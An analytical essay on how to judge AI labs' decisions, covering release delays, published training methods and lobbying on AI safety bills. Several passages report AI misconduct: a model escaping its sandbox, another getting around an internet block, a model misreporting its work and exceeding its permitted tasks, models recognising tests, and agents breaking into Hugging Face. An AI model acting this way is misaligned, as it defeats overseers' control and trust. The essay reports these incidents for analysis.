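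Outcomes can still be relevant when judging a lab, because outsiders rarely know what it knew, whereas the students knew everything the doctor knew. ChatGPT's arrival after three months is some evidence that an early launch was likely, and perhaps that Anthropic could have foreseen it. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so they knew better than most people what their former colleagues could do. It is therefore reasonable to raise the invented 50 per cent, but raising it above 90 would need better evidence, such as a record showing that Anthropic expected OpenAI to launch that autumn.

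### The Mythos delay

Anthropic had Mythos-class models by February 2026, according to a reply by Amodei that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The limited release came on 7 April and the general release on 9 June. Anthropic therefore made at least two decisions, one about what to do with the model in February and March and another about whom to give it to in April. Most of the argument has been about the April decision.

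By April, Anthropic knew about more than the model's skill at finding software flaws. According to an opinion column in Mint, the model had also escaped from its sandbox, the sealed environment in which researchers test it, and had described how on public websites. A researcher found out when he received an unexpected email from it. The escape is alarming, but it hardly affects a verdict on the April release, because it happened during testing and would have happened whether or not Anthropic later sold the model. It matters much more to whether Anthropic should have built Mythos at all.

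General release without strong safeguards would clearly have been worse than what Anthropic did, since it would have given attackers the tool at the same time as the people repairing the software. The strongest alternative was to release a safeguarded version in April, but it is disputed whether Anthropic could have done so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic went from treating all existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version, Fable 5, in less than three months. Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Either Anthropic made rapid progress on safeguards that spring and needed to wait, or it had been too strict in April. Test results for the safeguards available in April and at Fable 5's release would help to settle which, and would change the verdict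 more than claims by critics or defenders about the company's sincerity.

Another option was to start the partner scheme earlier or open it to more organisations. About 50 had access, including Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike. The Mint column points out that every additional organisation is another possible source of a leak, so a larger scheme was not obviously safer. But smaller firms and public bodies had to wait for the partners to repair shared software, and got no help with their own software.

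Both the public and Anthropic gained from the delay. Amodei cites it when defending the company's record, saying that many companies secured their systems before models with these skills became widely available. Anthropic gave up revenue and, by his account, a good part of its lead of several months. It also received a great deal of publicity while it was reportedly in talks to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. The Mint columnist thinks Amodei probably meant what he said and the company benefited anyway, which seems fair.

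AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* reports that some developers suspected Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was expensive to run, but it offers no evidence from inside the company. A hidden commercial motive would not by itself change the verdict on the decision, because the risk of releasing the model was the same whatever the reason for withholding it. But if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone in April, a general release was never an option, and the company deserves no credit for rejecting it. The decision would then be only about which customers to serve first.

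### Anthropic's delayed training run

The Mythos delay kept a finished model from the public. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic also delayed a new model by moving the start of pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety progress was not good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

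He announced the delay on 30 November, but the company had decided on it earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in its stock market filing of 26 October, of a delay of "more than a month" to protect the new model from theft. An assessor should therefore judge the decision by what Anthropic knew in October. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher after the announcement, but this is little evidence of whether the decision was wise. It may not even show that investors approved, because a major index provider was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

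Starting training in November and changing nothing else is the weakest alternative to the delay. Anthropic was also moving staff to safety and security work, which it could have done without delaying. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved, with more than 100 to follow, and that over 18,000 security issues had been fixed in the company's internal systems. So the best alternative was probably to move the same people and begin training on time. The delay was useful only if some of their work had to be done before training began.

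Some of the work plausibly had to come before training. Anthropic has been improving its pretraining data to make the model better aligned, and it is hard to change what a model learned from once it has been trained. The case for security work is less clear. Thieves cannot steal a finished model before it exists, so Anthropic could perhaps have completed some of its defences during training. But a training run produces partial versions of the model, and the methods behind it are worth stealing from the first day.

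Amodei described the six weeks as substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that they are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese developers. Outside evidence gives his view some support. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week halt to all progress would equal about three months of progress in 2025, but the delay did not stop all progress, since Anthropic had released new models on 9 November and could continue research other than the new pretraining run.

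Rivals gained six weeks to catch up. If the work succeeds, everyone whom a stolen or badly aligned model would harm also benefits. Anthropic gained a reputation for restraint just after its listing. Tech Trenches is right that nobody outside can audit the dates, but the article still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a stock market filing carries legal risk. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, calls the delay a meaningful sacrifice, though he is otherwise very critical of the company. He had left about three months before he wrote the letter, so his praise is not inside confirmation.

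The verdict would be much less favourable if it turned out that Anthropic lacked the chips to begin in November, or that it started in January without meeting its own standards. External evaluators working inside the company could check both. As of December 2026 the result is unknown, so nobody can yet judge the decision by its outcome.

### OpenAI's cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with anyone.

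Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the problem as partly a trade-off. AI models can be lazy when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between making this one more persistent and making sure it did not do things without permission. Eight days earlier, a model in training had gotten around a block on its internet access. Mint reports that this was a different model, so OpenAI's response to that incident was a separate decision about training.

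OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which the company had started to release on 3 September. The choice was therefore between two models with similar uses, so waiting was a smaller sacrifice than it had been for Anthropic in 2022, when Claude was its only product in prospect. The comparison still depends on how safe the older model was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether models given very difficult or impossible tasks would attack targets they had no permission to attack. Without the safeguards used in the public product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

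According to Mint, the UK government's AI Security Institute got a less comforting result, finding GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. In any such test, a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. That makes it harder to say how much safer Astra was than its successor, GPT-6.1. It does not make GPT-6.1 look any better, because that model did worse even when it might have known it was being tested.

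Users gained most directly from the cancellation, because they would have given the model access to their files and accounts. OpenAI gained too, since a model that misreports its own work is a bad product. That benefit can also make the decision good, but it means the decision shows less about what OpenAI would do when safety and sales conflict.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. The most useful evidence would be both models' results on the same tests. If GPT-6.2 exceeded its permissions and misreported its work as often as GPT-6.1, the delay achieved little. Even then, cancelling in September could have been right given what OpenAI knew at the time, but releasing in November would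 need its own justification.

### When the defence depends on the lab

Companies usually defend a release, or a refusal to wait, by saying that they had to stay at the frontier. According to 80,000 Hours, every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic has a further argument, that its safety research and its race to the top are supposed to need a place at the frontier, and releases pay for staying there. On this view, the release makes the world safer even if the product adds some danger.

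This is an *existence-dependent defence*, one that works only if it is good for the lab to exist or to stay ahead. Someone who thinks the world would be better without Anthropic at the frontier can accept every other step and still conclude that a release is harmful because it keeps the company there. The defence could apply to the first public release of Claude in 2023, or to Claude 3 a year later. By contrast, the argument for giving the Mythos partners the model first was that they could repair software before attackers found the flaws, and it works just as well for someone who wishes Anthropic had never been founded.

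A simple way to recognise such a defence is to put another lab's name in it. "We had to release this to stay ahead" sounds much less convincing to Anthropic's supporters when OpenAI says it. OpenAI has a similar rule, added to its safety framework in 2025, that allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If the reason for the rule is that OpenAI must keep up, that is an existence-dependent defence. The reason could instead be that once one dangerous system is available, a second adds little risk. That may be false, but people can test it without deciding whether OpenAI should exist.

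The invented numbers for 2022 can be divided in the same way. The 0.135 points of risk avoided came from postponing the race, whichever lab did it. The 0.05 points lost came from Anthropic having less influence, which is a loss only if its influence is good. Someone who thinks its influence is good values waiting at 0.135 − 0.05 = 0.085 points, while someone who thinks it equally harmful adds the 0.05 instead and gets 0.185. Both should approve of the delay, so they can agree on the decision without settling whether Anthropic should exist.

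A supporter and an opponent of the company would disagree about a release that directly adds 0.10 points of risk and gives the company influence that could lower or raise the risk by 0.15 points. The supporter would think that the release lowers the risk by 0.05 points overall, and the opponent that it raises it by 0.25. More facts about the product would not resolve this, because they disagree about the effect of the company's influence.

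An existence-dependent defence can still be correct, but it is always available, because almost any profitable release helps a lab stay ahead. In his letter, Zarkesh writes that when people believe Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, they find it easier to justify compromises that keep it in front. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. This is one former employee's impression, and the 2026 delays are evidence against it. But anyone who uses the defence should at least say how much of a lead the release would give the company and what the company intends to do with it. A lead makes people safer only if the company is prepared to give some of it up, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or uses it to persuade others to be more careful.

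## Judging decisions that reach outside the lab: publishing a method and backing a bill

When a lab publishes a training method or backs a law, most of the effect happens at other companies, because any lab can use the method and the law binds all of them. A delayed release, by contrast, mostly changes what one company does. Publishing a method and backing a law are therefore the easiest decisions to judge without first settling whether the lab should exist, since who invented a method or drafted a law doesn't change how well the method works or what force the law has.

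Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each add 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and that one of them publishes a method that cuts the risk from every lab by a tenth. The total falls by 1 point, and 0.8 of that comes from the other four labs. Publishing may also bring the lab prestige and recruits, which a supporter of the lab counts as a gain and an opponent as a loss. But the two would disagree about publishing only if the opponent thought the prestige and recruits added more than 1 point of risk, which is half of what the lab now adds.

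Anthropic's supporters would add that rivals copy its methods and lawmakers read its letters only because it is at the frontier. If so, that counts in favour of the company's existence, but it doesn't show that the company used its influence well on any given occasion. Whether it did depends on the particular method or clause of the bill.

### Publishing a training method

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*. Until then, labs had mostly taught chatbots to behave by paying people to compare pairs of answers and training the model to produce the kind they preferred. This was slow and expensive, the raters had to read a lot of unpleasant text, and the models often learned to dodge awkward questions. Bai and colleagues used the model to do much of this work.

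Their method has two stages. In the first, researchers ask a model trained only to be helpful for something harmful, such as advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi. They tell it to criticise its answer against a written principle, then rewrite it. After several rounds, they train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each question and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices, instead of human ratings of harmlessness, to reward the model for better answers. People still rated helpfulness. The list of principles is the "constitution".

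Bai and colleagues found that the resulting assistant was less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness. It tended to explain why it objected to a request instead of just refusing.

Other developers soon used the idea. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared feedback from an AI with feedback from people. Raters judged 88 per cent of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, against 76 per cent after training on human feedback. In 2024, engineers at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, published a recipe for applying Anthropic's method to such models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes using the approach with the model's own votes as feedback.

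Publishing the method benefited competitors as well as safety, as DeepSeek's reason for using it shows. DeepSeek reported that the method greatly improved its model's scores on subjective evaluations, in which judges rate how good the answers are. A chatbot that explains itself instead of refusing is safer in some respects and also easier to sell. AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, so the method also lowers the cost of building a competing product. Bai and colleagues acknowledged the further danger that making it easier to train a model to behave as its creators intend also helps creators with bad intentions.

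Anthropic could instead have kept the method for Claude, or published the results without the recipe. The method probably would not have stayed secret for long, because OpenAI researchers had published work on models that criticise their own answers six months earlier, and Google was running its own experiments within a year. If others would have found the method within a year or so, publishing it brought forward both its safety and commercial benefits by about that much. The benefit probably outweighed the harm, because the industry was about to sell chatbots to hundreds of millions of people anyway and had no cheap way to make them refuse dangerous requests sensibly. Someone who thinks that better chatbots mainly attract investment, and so speed up the race, could reasonably disagree, though the same objection would apply if Google had published the method first.

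### Publishing research into how models work

Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Some of the people most worried about AI have argued that not all of it should be published, even though it looks like the safest kind of research to publish.

One argument for publishing is that outsiders need the methods to check a lab's claims. If a company announces that it has looked inside its model and found no sign of deceit, other people can't judge the claim unless they know how it looked. Open work also gets tested faster. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) described a way of separating the jumbled activity of a small network into features, patterns that each correspond to something a person can recognise. The next year, Anthropic researchers applied the technique to a full-sized Claude model and found features related to deception and dangerous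 code. Google DeepMind released free tools of the same kind for its open models, and in 2025 its researchers reported that the technique had done badly on some practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests, so other teams could avoid wasting time on the same approach.

The main argument against publishing is that people who understand how a model works can also make it more capable. Nate Soares made this argument in a 2023 post, *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported the research, but thought researchers should keep it private once it could significantly advance the frontier. Interpretability work had already helped improve a model design in one small case. In 2022, Anthropic published work on induction heads, the parts of a model that notice a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. Researchers designing an alternative to the standard kind of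 network then used similar tasks to find what their design lacked, and improved it. Their design did not overtake the standard one, so the harm was slight.

A published lie detector could also stop working. If a careless lab trains its model to pass the test, the model may learn to hide what the test looks for. Keeping the test secret reduces that risk, but then outsiders can't tell whether it works. Sharing it with a few evaluators under an agreement would partly avoid both problems.

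A lab may withhold a finding because it doesn't want anyone to build more powerful models with it, or only because it doesn't want its rivals to. The second reason is the existence-dependent defence again, since it makes the world safer only if this lab ought to stay ahead. An outsider can sometimes tell which reason applies by finding out whether the lab uses the finding in its own next model. A lab that withholds a result as too dangerous to share, then uses it to train faster, has gained an advantage over its rivals without slowing the race. It may be able to justify that, but not by saying the result is too dangerous to share.

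### OpenAI publishes its pretraining losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published numbers that labs normally guard as trade secrets. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and *loss* measures how badly it predicts:

loss = − (1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, which is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.99 gives a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, like guessing a coin toss.

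In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's models on a fixed sample of its code that was kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, and Pachocki wrote that results in mathematics became groundbreaking once the company moved to a model at about 0.76.

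The most alarming information was how fast loss was falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one, though this is a crude extrapolation from a few recent models.

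Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

Pachocki wants labs to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for example by finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. People who want a slower race welcomed the disclosure because an agreement needs something labs can measure. Microsoft followed by reporting a loss of 0.819 for one of its own models on OpenAI's test. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution.

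Kaplan doubts that loss would work as a limit on its own. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports his comparison of losses with scores on a general index of capability:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
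| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that labs would game the number, and that a cap on pretraining alone could push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine measures including capability tests, outside auditors inside the labs, and a wait before a lab uses a new model to help build the next one.

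Rivals also have reasons to doubt OpenAI's motive. It chose a test made from its own private code, which most competitors cannot run. It also has an internal model beyond those it has released, so a limit that exempted existing models could protect its lead. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of freely downloadable models would accept a shared cap. But publishing the figures also hurts OpenAI because, as Pachocki admits, they show competitors where it stands.

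None of this changes what the numbers show. Kaplan's best objection to the limit uses OpenAI's own figures, so the disclosure was useful even to someone who rejects the proposal. The main danger of publishing the figures is that evidence of rapid progress could push competitors to move faster. OpenAI could have avoided that by giving the figures privately to METR, but Microsoft and Anthropic would then have had less reason to publish theirs. Publishing looks like the better choice, even to someone who wishes OpenAI had never existed.

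### Three things to separate when a lab backs a bill

A lab that supports a bill can change what the bill says and how likely it is to pass. It also has motives. The first two determine the value of its decision:

value = (p₁ × T₁) − (p₀ × T₀)

T is how much the bill would reduce risk if it became law, and p is the chance that it does. The subscript 0 means without the lab's involvement, and 1 means with it. The formula does not include the lab's motive. Suppose a bill would lower risk by 1 point and has a 20 per cent chance of passing, so the expected reduction is 0.20 points. If a lab gets lawmakers to weaken the bill so that it would lower risk by only 0.6 points, but the lab's support raises the chance of passing to 40 per cent, the expected reduction is 0.24 points and the lab has helped. If the chance rises only to 30 per cent, the expected reduction is 0.18 points and the lab has done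 harm.

T also depends on the law that would otherwise apply. A federal bill that replaces good state laws with weaker rules can have a negative T, in which case the lab does more harm by campaigning for it more effectively.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, to be able to shut their models down, and to take care to avoid disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

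Anthropic wrote to the Assembly on 23 July offering support if lawmakers amended the bill. Its main request was to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred. Under its proposal, the state could act if a company failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe, but the company would decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider how good the plan had been. Anthropic also asked lawmakers to drop a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

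In August, lawmakers removed the division and sharply limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this and still had concerns about parts of it. OpenAI opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

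The amendments weakened the bill in the way that matters most for a catastrophe, since penalties after the event are little use if the event is bad enough. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules could force companies to do pointless things. That was a fair worry in 2024, but it is a better argument for flexible rules than for a weaker regulator.

The support's effect on the bill's chances is harder to judge. A leading lab's public statement that the benefits probably outweighed the costs made it somewhat easier politically for Newsom to sign, but a warmer letter would have helped more. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, which Anthropic's amendments did not address. The veto doesn't show that the letter was a mistake, because Anthropic did not know in August what Newsom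 would decide.

### California's SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less strict. It required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, protected whistleblowers, and imposed fines on companies that broke their published commitments. It gave the state no power to block a model. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

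Anthropic wrote in its endorsement that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other labs already followed. It also gave the best argument for such a law, which is that competitive pressure could tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure work, and a legal duty would stop them. Cynics can take the endorsement as an admission that the law required nothing new of Anthropic, but a law that only requires current good practice is still useful if that practice would otherwise decline.

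Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, later conceded that transparency laws were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. When Anthropic endorsed the law, it pointed out weaknesses, including the use of a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models to cover. The threshold now looks like a serious weakness. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less training compute than that.

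The endorsement came within days of the final votes, so it could do little to shape the text, but it may have helped persuade a governor who had vetoed the previous bill. Amodei says that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed and that other parties were the obstacle. Outsiders can't confirm this from the public endorsement, but they could check it against drafts or letters from the negotiations.

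### The federal draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

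Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026) sets out most of the differences in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards | Certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Updating the rules | Strong power for the government | Almost none |
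| Stopping a model | Stronger emergency power | Commerce must persuade a federal court, which owes its judgement no deference |
| State law | Overrides state laws on frontier AI | Does the same, and also stops states suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The draft was better in some ways. Hashim credits it with good rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier labs had offered, though weaker than FRONTIER.

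The provision on state law weakened its case the most. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the draft would leave people less protected than existing law, because it took away state courts' power to stop a model and set a very high bar for federal courts to do so. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model running. If Calvin is right, T is negative, and the draft would have been worse than no bill.

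The draft also fell short of Anthropic's earlier positions. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", without saying the harm had to be imminent. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes its June statement that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed, which its draft hardly allowed.

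### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted. He explained that the draft turned ideas from the June framework into legal language at the request of congressional offices, and left out some things Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the wording on state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He pointed out that the threshold figures came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to revisit them.

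He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a guard against abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because in June the Commerce Department had placed export controls on the company's Fable model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought someone who took safety seriously might still limit such powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

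Mowshowitz accepted that abuse was a danger but thought the remedy was wrong. He would let the government take a dangerous model down first and have a court review the order quickly afterwards. This seems the better design, because wrongly blocking a model costs a company some weeks of revenue, which is less serious than the permanent harm a wrongly permitted model could do. It would also protect a lab from a vindictive official, provided the review was quick.

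In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. He argued that this incident would not have triggered the draft's powers, because it killed no one and caused less than $1 billion in damage. He is probably right about the power to block, but Cimino said the draft also required companies to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

By late November, Amodei was asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, these included government power to block unsafe models, employee-like access for evaluators, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also opposed broadly overriding state law.

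### Did Anthropic weaken the bills it supported?

Critics see a pattern of Anthropic asking for regulation in public and for weaker regulation in private. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 supports them, since it requested the cuts to the bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* offers further support. Unnamed sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a bipartisan Senate bill, partly because the company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. But they also said that Anthropic had pushed for companies to disclose their risks publicly, which would have made the bill stronger.

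Anthropic answers that it has backed laws its competitors resisted, sometimes to its political disadvantage. The record supports some of this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and Encode support a Massachusetts bill whose AI provisions OpenAI objects to. Anthropic is most fairly described as consistently favouring disclosure but being much warier of letting officials stop the company. It can sincerely support a bill and still weaken the part that matters most to its critics.

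A legislator deciding how to vote mainly needs to know how the bill would change existing law. A lab's support matters when the legislator is counting votes or deciding whether to accept an amendment in exchange for an endorsement. It also matters when a company such as Anthropic circulates its own draft, because opponents of regulation can then argue that even Anthropic asks for no more, and a stronger bill may lose support.

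Motive is the least useful of the three, though it can show a legislator where to read closely. A company has an interest in who pays the evaluators, what a judge must weigh, and which state laws the bill overrides, so those clauses deserve the most suspicion. But a bad clause is equally bad whether Anthropic wrote it out of greed, fear of the White House, or haste. On evaluators, Bullock asked whether Anthropic, which obviously trusts itself to choose good ones, would trust OpenAI to do the same.

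## Why the two verdicts can point in opposite directions

A lab can delay a risky release, publish a useful method and back a good bill, and still leave the world more dangerous than it would have been without the lab. The opposite can happen too. To see why, compare the risk of catastrophe in three worlds:

- N is the no-lab world.
- D is a world in which the lab exists but follows default conduct, as a typical rival would.
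- A is the actual world, in which the lab made its own choices.

The effect of the lab's existence is A − N, which splits into two parts:

A − N = (D − N) + (A − D)

The equation holds whatever the numbers are, because D cancels out. D − N is the presence effect, and A − D is the effect of the lab's distinctive choices. These numbers measure risk, so a plus sign means harm. Here are two invented labs:

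| | N | D | A | Presence effect | Effect of choices | Existence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful newcomer | 20.0% | 21.5% | 20.8% | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Careless newcomer | 20.0% | 18.5% | 19.2% | −1.5 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

The careful newcomer's choices cut the risk by 0.7 points compared with a typical rival's, but its existence raised the risk by 0.8 points. The careless newcomer's choices, which might include lobbying against a good law, added 0.7 points compared with a typical rival's. Its arrival still made the world safer overall, perhaps because it took staff and money from a much more reckless company.

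Some critics see Anthropic as a careful newcomer of this kind. One guessed on a forum that an average AI company does 100 units of harm for every dollar it spends and that Anthropic does 75. If that is right, Anthropic deserves credit for behaving better than average, but the world would still be better without it.

The effect of choices compares the lab's conduct with default conduct, while a decision verdict compares it with the lab's best alternative. Suppose the best choices open to the careful newcomer would have brought the risk down to 20.3 per cent. Its record is then 0.7 points better than a typical rival's and 0.5 points worse than it could have been. Even those choices would have left the risk 0.3 points higher than if the lab did not exist. An opponent who accepts these numbers can therefore praise one decision after another and still think the lab should not exist.

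### A third lab in a two-lab race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger of a catastrophe. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning but adds to the danger for every lab. Because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, they all go faster than they would if they chose a speed together. Adding a lab makes this worse, since each one then counts a smaller share and has another rival to beat.

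With two labs, each spends 11 per cent of its computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each spends 50 per cent and the chance is 75 per cent. Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three holds back and the other two respond in their own interest. If we treat that lab as the newcomer, we can find the presence effect and the effect of its restraint by subtraction, though Gan does not do this.

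| Newcomer's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Presence effect | Effect of choices | Existence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (races like the others) | 75% | +22 | 0 | +22 |
| 10% | 68% | +22 | −7 | +15 |
| 5% | 65% | +22 | −10 | +12 |
| 0.06% (almost stops) | 57% | +22 | −18 | +4 |

Even a newcomer that almost gave up this research would leave the world 4 points more dangerous than if it had never arrived. Its rivals would slow down, but only to 35 per cent, far above the 11 per cent they would have chosen without it.

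Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration. The model's result depends on its assumptions. The newcomer brings its own computing power instead of taking it from a worse company, every lab spends the same 5 per cent on safety, and no lab learns from another's safety research. A supporter of Anthropic would dispute all of these assumptions.

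In the model, a newcomer could also justify its existence. A rule that held all three labs to the pace that suited them as a group would cut the chance of catastrophe to 6 per cent. If everyone accepted such a rule because of the newcomer's influence, its existence would lower the risk by 47 percentage points. The case for Anthropic's existence therefore depends much more on its hopes of influencing laws and industry standards than on its own restraint, at least in a world like Gan's.

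### Pressure on rivals to hurry

The presence effect is easy to overlook because it isn't tied to any single decision that people can praise or condemn. The best-documented example is from autumn 2022, when Anthropic was holding back the first Claude. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that rumours of the chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November. People familiar with the matter said that Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI had been considering a launch in March 2023, alongside GPT-4, but it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

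Anthropic made the cautious choice, but OpenAI hurried anyway because it had heard that Claude existed. Without Anthropic, the public race might have started in mid-March 2023, when OpenAI planned to launch. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was ready, and the public had noticed, the race might have started around the end of August 2022. It actually started at the end of November. On those dates, Anthropic's existence brought the race forward by about six and a half months, and its decision to wait pushed it back by three. Overall, its existence still brought the race forward by about three and a half months, even though waiting was a good decision.

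This assumes that OpenAI would have kept to March without Anthropic, which is doubtful. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some OpenAI executives feared rival companies in general would release chatbots first, and thought that launching something with an older model would bring in feedback to improve the next one. If those reasons were enough on their own, Anthropic's existence may have changed the date very little.

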